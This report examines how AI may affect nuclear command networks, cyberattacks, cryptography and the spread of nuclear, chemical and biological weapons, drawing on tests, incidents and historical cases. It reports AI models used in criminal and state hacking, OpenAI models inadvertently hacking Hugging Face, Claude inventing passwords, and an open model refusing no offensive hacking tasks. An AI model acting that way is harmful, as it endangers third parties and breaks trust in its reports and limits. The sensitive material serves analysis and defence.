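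Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their study cannot show whether the models would be worse advisers than people. Max Lamparth and colleagues had earlier compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive. But experts advised by AI might behave differently from both models and experts acting alone. The European Leadership Network recommends experimental war games on this question. Researchers could give AI advice to some human teams and not to others facing the same crisis.

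## Tests and incidents of AI-aided computer attack

A president who decides to retaliate still has to get the order to the crews who fire the missiles. An enemy who could block that order could prevent retaliation without finding any submarines, so AI that made computer attacks much more effective could support the balance view. It could also support the spread view, by giving criminals and weak states tools that only the strongest intelligence services used to have. The public evidence about criminals and weak states is far better than the evidence about nuclear networks, because companies and governments now test the hacking skills of AI systems every few months, while no government publishes the design of its nuclear networks.

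### How a launch order reaches the weapons

In a nuclear command network, satellites and radars look for an attack, officers in command posts assess the data, and leaders use secret codes to prove that an order is genuine. Cables, radios and satellites then carry the order to the crews. States expect nuclear explosions to destroy parts of this network, so they build several versions of each part. The United States has command posts deep under mountains and aboard aircraft. One type of aircraft can launch the missiles in American silos by radio. It can also trail a wire several kilometres long to send submarines very low-frequency signals, which reach a little way into seawater.

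The most important nuclear command links do not run over the public internet, and some of the equipment is old. Until 2019 the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that carried nuclear orders. Analogue links such as voice radio contain little software for an attacker to exploit, but their modern replacements contain a lot. Attackers can also reach computers that are not connected to the internet. Around 2010 the Stuxnet program, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges whose control computers had no internet connection. The nuclear dangers that AI may bring, according to Generous and colleagues, include new ways to disrupt command and control and stronger attacks through suppliers.

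Some safeguards let crews act after losing contact with their government. Each new British prime minister writes by hand to the commander of each of the four missile submarines, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. These "letters of last resort" stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. A British crew can fire without receiving a code from London. Russia's Perimeter system was designed for a similar situation, which an attacker would create by silencing the Russian General Staff and then striking. By most accounts, officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining forces.

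### Blocking an order for half an hour

An attacker trying to block a launch order has to block every route the order could take, whereas a thief breaking into a company's network needs only one way in. Suppose a government can send the order by five independent routes. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of blocking each route has a 59 per cent chance of blocking all five. If the chance for each route rises to 99 per cent, the chance of blocking all five rises to 95 per cent. Command networks are still a tempting target, especially if the routes share a flaw, because five routes are far fewer than the hundred or more weapons the attacker would otherwise have to find.

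Backup launch routes matter because control centres can lose contact with their missiles. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut off underground control centres in Wyoming from 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour. Officials said the Air Force could still have sent the launch command from an aircraft.

An attacker could not easily tell beforehand whether an attack on a nuclear command network would work. Stuxnet's makers reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the type that Iran used. Nobody outside a nuclear state could build an equally good copy of its command network, because the network includes secret backup links and officers who would improvise. A trial against the real network might reveal the plan, and a routine update could remove the flaw it relied on shortly before the attack. AI might write better attack software, and perhaps adapt it during the attack, but it would still lack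 information about any backup link that spies had not found.

The damage would probably be temporary as well. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukrainian forces used. Those forces switched to other links, and the operator shipped replacement modems.

In a nuclear first strike, though, delaying the enemy's response by even half an hour would be valuable to the attacker. Launch on warning protects missiles in silos only if the order arrives before the attacker's warheads do. Two accurate warheads per silo might destroy nearly all the missiles in China's northern fields if China had not already fired them. A delay could also help the attacker's missile defence. Even if an attack on communications only spread the launches over several hours, the attacker would need fewer interceptors.

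Cutting off a submarine's communications for a day would gain an attacker little unless it found the boat in that time, because the crew would still have its missiles the next day. The attempt might also backfire, because a government that discovers hostile software in its command network during a crisis may conclude that a first strike is coming. Players in Schneider's war games who feared for their networks became more willing to delegate launch authority.

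Reading an enemy's messages could be more useful than blocking them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy suggests that AI might help a state hack the systems a rival uses to track and communicate with the rival's own submarines. Submarines on patrol rarely transmit, so an attacker would learn little from their radio traffic but might learn more from schedules kept on shore. Mobile launchers are more exposed if their crews report their positions by radio. This information is kept secret partly by encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it.

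### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. Both companies had already told the US government. They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027 to the "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and are not affected by these flaws.

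Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which also protects US government communications, had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up the same change. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said it would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

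It is unclear how much this matters to nuclear forces. The NSA addressed its warning to "national security systems". MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that these include military command and control and weapons equipment, but the NSA did not say that the weaknesses affect them. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency told operators to remove several encryption methods it does not approve for such networks, without saying that anyone had broken them. The NSA presumably still trusts larger versions of established methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, because it suggested them as a stopgap for equipment that cannot yet change. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, reprinted from The Wall Street Journal, adds that the significance of the findings is unclear.

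Launch orders may be safer than ordinary internet traffic because armed forces can deliver keys by hand. This avoids public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without earlier contact. The flaws appear to be in public-key methods, since the companies advise adopting the post-quantum standards that replace them. Neither company has said so, however. There is no public account of how Russia, China or Pakistan encrypts reports from its launchers.

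The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Messages from several years ago would not reveal where a launcher is today, but thousands of them could reveal which roads and hiding places its crews prefer.

The military value of breaking a code depends heavily on keeping the break secret. British codebreakers read German naval messages for much of the Second World War because Germany kept trusting its cipher machines. The December announcements gave every nuclear state a reason to change its encryption, even if it did not know which methods were weak. However, the companies made their discoveries over "recent months", and outsiders cannot tell whether American intelligence used them before the announcements or whether another country found the same weaknesses first.

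Changing to the new standards may not end the problem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the company's researchers had used AI to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also improved an attack on a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. In November the company published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards. The attack would require a quantum computer and does not threaten present systems, but Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in that mathematics.

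Generous and colleagues had explained in 2025 why AI might be good at this work. Six experts might spend a year and a million dollars developing one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At that price, even ideas with a tiny chance of success would be worth testing. The approach depends on results being easy to check. As *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out, anyone can verify a complete break by running its code, but a more subtle improvement may need a formal proof and experts to examine what it proves. An attack on a nuclear command network is much harder to check, because the attacker does not have the network to test it on.

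### What AI systems can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes two kinds of test. In one, models try 70 short tasks, from some that a data analyst might manage to others that usually require ten years' experience in security. In the other, they attack a simulated network on their own. One such network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and an attack on it involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

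GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, got about as far on this network as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, and stalled after about 11 steps. AISI thinks models may stall either because they lack a particular skill or because they cannot follow a long plan. Stronger closed models already existed, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest advances AISI had ever seen. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first have access to its strongest cyber abilities.

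The simulated networks are easier to attack than a nuclear command network in several ways. The model starts with access to the network, which would be one of the hardest steps against a system with no internet connection. No defenders respond, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI also gave each model ten attempts.

Researchers also measure progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that two leading models from early 2026 succeeded on half of the tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Among models released since 2024, that length had doubled every 5.7 months, and at that pace it would reach about ten hours by December 2026. One of the two models also reached about ten hours when it was allowed to work for longer on the tasks it had failed. Such skills would save an intelligence service a lot of work,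 but it would probably still need months or years to prepare an attack on a rival's command network, with much of that time spent recruiting people and gaining access.

### Attacks by criminals and states

Criminals were using AI well before these models appeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* covers Anthropic's August 2025 report on misuse of its Claude models. One criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money to keep it private. Another sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but seemed unable to write such software without help. North Koreans used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities, earning money for a government that spends heavily on nuclear weapons.

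Later in 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group got into only a few of them, and Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. A state that already had many skilled hackers had found AI useful mainly for doing more at once. The ransomware seller instead gained a new ability, the kind of gain that the spread view predicts.

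AI systems have also attacked computers without anyone intending it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If a similar accident hit a military network during a crisis, the victim might think the attack was deliberate.

None of these attacks came close to the harm a nuclear weapon or a pandemic could do. A long failure of hospitals or water supplies could kill many people, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that such services had only months to prepare. But the documented cases mostly involve stolen money and data. They are good evidence that AI spreads a harmful skill, but only weak evidence that it gives more people the means of mass killing,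 which also takes materials and laboratory work.

### How long a lead lasts

Closed models run on their developers' computers, so developers can monitor users, refuse requests and ban people. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the developer's supervision, and nobody can recall it after release. The time before an open-weight model matches an earlier closed one is therefore a rough measure of how long a capability stays exclusive.

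CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared GLM-5.2's hacking skills with those of earlier closed models, as AISI did. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a result from October 2026 for the newer GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach earlier leading scores for general ability.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
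|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

AISI had measured closed models' lead over open-weight models in hacking at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its figures the lead appears to be shrinking. Epoch AI's later result does not clearly continue that trend, and AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the jumps that closed models made in April.

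Some downloadable models are hard to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes and that running it needs at least eight expensive processors. Open models small enough for a single processor score much lower. But a criminal can rent computers at low cost. AISI estimated that a full attempt on its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models. Safeguards add little protection. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

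A lead of three to seven months would be too short for most of the plans behind the balance view, such as building thousands of interceptors, but it could be long enough for a computer attack that the leading state had already prepared. The measured lags start when a company releases its closed model, but OpenAI and Anthropic found the cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased models. A government with access to such models therefore has a longer lead than the table shows.

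### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software, often before attackers have models as good. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old methods and could still choose which new ones to trust (quoted in Willison, 2026). Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic.

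Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them, and even publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

A network can remain exposed even when its defenders fix most of its flaws. Suppose an attacker knows of ten flaws, any one of which is enough to break in, and the defenders have a 90 per cent chance of having fixed each. The attacker still has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one open. Hospitals and small companies are in this position, and few can repair everything quickly. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand no longer think it possible to keep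 powerful hacking abilities from malicious actors.

Nuclear states are better placed because only one route for a launch order has to survive, and they have the resources to inspect every route. But military equipment changes slowly. The NSA warned that some hardware may be impossible to update after purchase and wants operators to isolate and monitor systems they cannot repair immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Generous and colleagues complained in 2025 that American defence organisations could hardly use the best models for many of their most important needs, partly because they lacked the computers.

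Poorer nuclear states such as Pakistan and North Korea have fewer backup routes and no AI companies comparable to the American ones. But they can download a Chinese model that is a few months behind the best and use it to search their own command networks for flaws, without showing those networks to a foreign company. In computer security, the spread of AI to more actors therefore makes it harder for a leading state to disarm these states.

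## Historical cases: what has stopped small groups and new nuclear states

A computer attack needs little more than a computer and skill. A weapon of mass destruction also needs materials, equipment and people who can handle them, so AI may spread it much more slowly. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon writes that such weapons were already coming within terrorists' reach before AGI, which would speed up the trend. He doesn't present this as a formal argument, but it can be reconstructed from six premises:

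- Some people want to cause mass death.
- What stops them is mainly a lack of skill.
- AI can supply the skill.
- Safeguards on AI will not hold everywhere.
- Defences such as vaccines will not keep pace.
- Deterrence does not work on attackers whom nobody can find or who do not fear retaliation.

Fearon is less sure of some premises than others. He hopes AGI will also be good at designing vaccines, and that governments will cooperate to control it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But biotechnology has so many legitimate uses that he expects forbidden work to be very hard to monitor. He worries slightly less about states than about individuals and small groups, because states can deter one another and must avoid infecting their own people. In a footnote, he qualifies the second premise. Someone who learns how to make a chemical or biological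 agent still has to produce and deliver it in quantity. That is difficult, and the authorities are more likely to notice it. But he fears AGI could remove part of this obstacle by helping people create diseases that spread by themselves.

A simple calculation shows why the second premise matters. Suppose that one person in 100 million, or about 80 people worldwide, would try to cause mass death, and that one in a thousand of them has the skill. The expected number of capable attackers is then 0.08. If AI gave the skill to one in ten, that number would rise to 8. But if only one in a thousand of those skilled attackers could also get the materials, the expected number with both would be 0.008. Past cases may show whether skill or materials has been the greater obstacle, and whether attackers fear being caught.

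### Designing a nuclear weapon

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists to design one from public information alone. Both had recently finished their doctorates, according to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records. The laboratory gave them computing help but kept them away from its weapon designers. They could discuss the work with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give away secrets through their reactions. A third physicist later joined, and one of the original two left. Livermore called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might acquire the bomb.

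After about three person-years of work, the physicists had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to make. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in a truck. James Frank, a weapon designer at the laboratory, told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody built it. According to the Nuclear Museum, two reviewers reported disagreements between the laboratory's more detailed calculations and the physicists' own. Censors have blacked out so much of the review that outsiders cannot tell how serious the disagreements were.

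Frank did not think just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. AI might now let less talented people do the same work. But design was a small part of what a country would need. According to the experiment's records, a reactor and processing plants would have cost $60 million, or roughly $600 million today. Running them would have taken several hundred staff and another $10 million a year. Even if an AI had done the whole design in an afternoon, it would have saved less than 1 per cent of the labour needed over a few years.

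*Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes the 1967 report as an official finding that essentially no secrets remained in nuclear weapon design. If that was true, something other than secrecy has stopped most countries since. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are still only nine. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts roughly ten other advanced states that know how to produce nuclear material but have not built weapons. Treaties, alliances and their own preferences restrain these states, and they would learn little that they need from AI.

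### What Libya bought from A. Q. Khan

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold technology for making fissile material, which the Nth Country physicists had been able to assume they would have. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a company involved in developing centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. He took designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan. Even with these, Pakistan needed about a decade and a government's resources to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

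Libya also received drawings of a nuclear warhead, but its officials told inspectors that they had nobody competent to evaluate them. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, soon after Western governments had intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts. At that point it had no working enrichment plant. Iran and North Korea, which had more engineers and more industry, built working plants with similar technology.

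The comparison complicates a common argument against the spread view. Ian Stewart, a proliferation specialist quoted in Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026), says that AI will not help states build nuclear weapons they could not otherwise build. He says it cannot produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb, and he sees no evidence that language models can pass on the practical skills involved. He is right that AI cannot produce fissile material, but making it takes expertise as well as machines, and Libya lacked expertise even after buying many of the parts. AI could help most in a state like Libya, with money, a determined government and too few engineers. Such a state would still need a factory's worth of precise equipment and several years in which nobody stopped it.

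Specialists expect modest help of this kind. *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) draws on a year of interviews and surveys, conducted for a US defence agency, with experts on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question. They thought AI might help improve enrichment or find faults in it, but that the secrecy of the relevant data would limit this.

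A terrorist group could not realistically build an enrichment plant, so it would have to steal fissile material or buy it from a thief. Countries keep most of this material behind fortified barriers and armed guards, as VCDNP's *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) describes. Police have seized small amounts since the early 1990s, but there is no public record of a terrorist group obtaining enough for a bomb. A group that did would have overcome the main material barrier, and its skill would then matter much more. Robert Selden, one of the Nth Country physicists, thought a group could succeed if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. AI could reduce the technical skill a group needs, which makes guarding the material more important.

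AI might also help thieves, for example by attacking a site's computers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that AI may accelerate existing threats to nuclear sites rather than create entirely new ones.

### Hiding a nuclear programme and finding one

Inspectors look mainly for fissile material production, because it needs large buildings and often releases detectable traces. A team can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory. AI that only helped with design would therefore speed up a stage that inspectors rarely see. If it also helped states make their own equipment in ordinary workshops, inspectors would lose some of their best warning signs. But inspectors can also use AI to search satellite images and trade records for hidden plants.

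Allison and Herzog model this as a race. They give states' ability to hide a programme a score, P, and the world's ability to detect one a score, D. The larger P − D is, the more likely a secret programme is to escape notice. Detection starts ahead, by 50 to 20. P then rises along a smooth curve, because companies improve AI for commercial reasons. D rises in occasional steps, because governments have usually improved monitoring only after a shock, such as the discovery in 1991 of a large Iraqi programme that inspectors had mostly missed. Allison and Herzog assume that a state starts a secret weapon programme once every 20 years on average, and calculate how many attempts would escape detection in a decade:

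| Time for P to double at first | Slow progress in detection | Large, early investment in detection | Slow progress, and more states try as detection weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | Almost 0 | 0.17 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 |

In the fastest case, P overtakes D after little more than a year, so even a large investment in detection comes too late to help much. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then do better to control the AI itself or to reduce states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

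Allison and Herzog offer these figures as illustrations rather than forecasts, and the results depend heavily on their assumptions. The scores have no units, and nobody has measured how much AI helps a state hide a plant. The highest figure, 1.44, comes largely from assuming that up to four times as many states would try once they expected to escape detection. An undetected attempt can also fail to produce a weapon, as Libya's long failure showed. The starting rate of one attempt in 20 years is uncertain too. They compare it with four programmes uncovered since 1991, two of which had begun earlier, but they cannot count any that remain secret.

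Some researchers doubt that states could make good use of AI in a nuclear programme. Allison and Herzog cite Alexander Montgomery, who argues that states often struggle to absorb complex new tools into such programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that most states will already have skilled users, much as Ukraine's drone racers formed the core of its military drone operations. Familiarity with AI would help a state that already had engineers, but it would not have supplied the experienced centrifuge operators that Libya lacked.

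### A filter for nuclear questions

AI companies have trouble measuring how much their models help with developing nuclear weapons, because governments keep the relevant knowledge secret. When OpenAI tested its o1 model in 2024, it concluded from unclassified information that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon. It added that a full test would need the US Department of Energy's involvement.

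Anthropic has since worked with that department's National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff spent a year testing whether Claude would give dangerous answers and then gave the company a list of warning signs. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains how the company turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations the way a spam filter sorts email. In a test on hundreds of invented conversations, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the worrying ones and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.

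Real conversations are a harder test for the classifier because almost none of them are worrying. Its overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent implies that nearly three-quarters of the test conversations were worrying, so if there were 500 in the test, only about 135 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would have about a one in four chance of flagging none of those 135, but it would raise about 10,000 false alarms in every million real conversations. In use, the classifier did flag some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second program cleared them by reviewing several flagged conversations together.

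The filter also covers only conversations with Claude, so a state or group could avoid it by using an open-weight model only a few months behind the best. This matters less for nuclear weapons, because the filter protects information and the main barrier is getting the material.

### Dirty bombs

A radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. No terrorist group has set one off, even though it takes far less skill than a nuclear weapon and the radioactive materials used in hospitals and factories around the world are usually under much lighter guard than fissile material. Such a weapon would probably kill few people beyond those hurt by the blast, but the contamination could close part of a city.

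If a lack of skill were the main thing stopping terrorists, there should have been more attacks of this kind. Bajema and Zarka suggest another reason unusual weapons are rare: groups compare them with conventional ones, which are easier to get and control. Most also prefer methods they already know. Information about biological weapons has become easier to find over the past 30 years, but few groups have gone from interest to action. This is evidence against the second premise for terrorists in general, but weaker evidence about the rare group that wants to kill as many people as possible.

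### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began as a yoga studio in the 1980s, was such a group. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should bring about the apocalypse. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and that its senior members included a doctor and a man with postgraduate training in virology.

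The cult pursued nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but only the chemical ones worked. It bought land in Australia in the hope of finding uranium for a nuclear bomb, but the plan failed. Its biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 apparently harmed nobody. In March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

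Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed members of the Aum cult, some of them on death row. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports his explanation of why Aum's chemical programme did better than its biological one. He said a trained chemist can largely follow written instructions, but work with bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Researchers call this tacit knowledge, skill that people learn only by practice and cannot fully write down. The virologist who led Aum's biological work had never worked with bacteria.

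Poor management also contributed to the failure. Aum began mass production before confirming that the earlier stages had worked, and it carried out attacks even though its own tests had shown no effect. Asahara changed priorities on a whim. He eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

An AI tutor could have pointed out some of Aum's mistakes, but Asahara might not have listened, since he had ignored the evidence he already had. His followers also searched Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that caused earthquakes. A better-run group would gain more from the same advice. Money, staff and determination were not enough for Aum, but its case does not establish how much of the missing skill an AI could have supplied.

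### How much practical skill AI could replace

Some tacit knowledge is advice that nobody has written down, such as what an experienced technician suspects first when an experiment fails. AI could learn some of this from laboratory records or work it out from a user's description of the problem. People acquire dexterity, however, by repeating a task. James Frank expressed similar doubts about nuclear blueprints in the 1960s, saying that a stolen set might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find that "the transfer of knowledge and understanding is much more difficult".

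Most of the experts whom Bajema and Zarka consulted thought that AI would be "an accelerator, not an equaliser", helping people who already had skills and resources more than beginners. Many remarked that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers. This is a reasonable reading of cases like Aum's, but most of these experts came from the United States and its allies, and they gave their opinions before the much stronger models of 2026. Bajema and Zarka themselves expect the need for practical skill to become less of a barrier if AI gains control of capable robots. OpenAI already treats its recent models as highly capable in biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Measuring how much these models help a beginner takes controlled trials, because nobody in the historical cases had anything like them.

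In the other well-known attack, in 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of outside scientists later said that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skill, material and equipment and needed no tutor, so the case cannot show which of the three is missing for others.

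### Whether attackers fear being caught

A threat of nuclear retaliation means little to a group with no territory, but Aum feared the police. Even members who wanted the world to end had reason to avoid prison until they had finished their preparations. The cult avoided ordering from legitimate suppliers because investigators might trace the purchases. When police arrested three of its leaders over a land fraud in 1990, it expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, although the police did not know about them. It did not restart the biological work until 1992.

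The police also missed several chances. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building, and officers took samples that nobody tested until after the sarin attack two years later. Bleek thinks the lack of consequences for earlier crimes, including murders, emboldened the cult. He suggests that a strong response to smaller crimes can prevent larger ones. The last premise of the spread view is therefore too strong for organised groups. It fits better with a lone attacker who expects to die or remain anonymous. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on Ivins.

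AI could weaken this kind of deterrence by letting plotters manage with fewer people. If each member of a plot has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, a group of 12 has a 46 per cent chance of discovery, compared with 5 per cent for someone working alone. But a lone plotter would have to do all the practical work, which is where AI helps least.

### Which barriers are open to AI

The cases suggest that AI will affect different weapons very unevenly:

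| Barrier | What it mainly consists of | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a nuclear weapon | Information | Reduce the time and talent needed |
| Producing fissile material | Industrial plant and experienced staff | Help a state run a plant or hide it |
| Stealing fissile material | Guards and physical security | Help with planning and computer attacks |
| Making a dirty bomb | Access to radioactive material | Very little |
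| Making a chemical weapon | Materials, equipment and training | Provide some of the training |
| Making a biological weapon | Practical skill, with some control of materials | Perhaps a lot, if advice can replace practice |
| Keeping a plot secret | Loyalty and organisation | Reduce the number of people involved |

The view that AGI mainly spreads destructive capabilities to more actors is weakest for nuclear weapons, because AI cannot supply fissile material, the scarcest ingredient. It is strongest for biological weapons, because skill is a larger part of the barrier and, as Bajema and Zarka point out, much of the equipment has ordinary commercial uses. Fearon's main example, a pathogen, fits this pattern.

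There are too few cases to say much about probabilities. Bleek knows of only two efforts by non-state attackers to make anthrax or a biological weapon that spreads through the air: Aum's and the one behind the 2001 letters. Neither caused mass death, but even if each had had a 50 per cent chance of doing so, there would have been a one-in-four chance that both would fail.

Other cases may be missing from the record. Japanese authorities learned of Aum's biological attacks only because the sarin attack led to arrests. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated food in local restaurants and made 751 people ill. Health officials at first blamed careless food handlers, and they learned a year later that the contamination was deliberate only because the commune's leader publicly accused some of his followers.

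## Trials of whether AI helps non-experts towards biological weapons

Researchers set beginners the same harmless task, give AI to only some of them, and compare the results. The difference, called uplift, is how much better people do with AI than with other tools such as a search engine. These trials are the most direct evidence on two premises of the spread view, namely whether would-be attackers mainly lack skill and whether AI can supply it.

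### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, so that the groups are likely to have similar talent and experience. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use AI. If the comparison group had no internet, the measured benefit of AI would include information that volunteers could have found on Google. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a substitute task, such as answering hard questions about viruses, writing a plan for experts to judge, or doing laboratory work with a harmless virus. Graders then score the work, ideally without knowing who had AI.

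Researchers often express the result as a ratio. If 10 per cent of the internet group succeed and 20 per cent of the AI group do, the uplift is twofold. Researchers also give a range of ratios that would fit the data. If the range includes 1, AI may have made no difference. A ratio can mislead without the underlying rates, because a rise from one success in a thousand to two in a thousand is also twofold.

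### Written tests

The first trials found no clear benefit from AI. In January 2024 RAND reported a trial in which 12 teams of three planned biological attacks on paper, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. In the same month OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and of the students' by 0.25, gains small enough to be due to chance. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, and RAND's chatbots refused some requests.

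In 2025 the non-profit SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about why an experiment has failed and how to fix it. About three dozen leading virologists averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A correct answer requires picking out every true statement from a list of 4 to 10, so a random guess succeeds at most once in 16 tries. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. The best models of 2026 score between 55 and 61 per cent. Anthropic's strongest models have stayed between 55 and 59 per cent since April, so the test no longer helps much in telling which of them is more dangerous.

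A model that can answer questions about biological weapons may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. In 2025 Anthropic asked groups of about eight to ten people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with its Claude Opus 4 model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company released the model under stricter protections partly because of this result.

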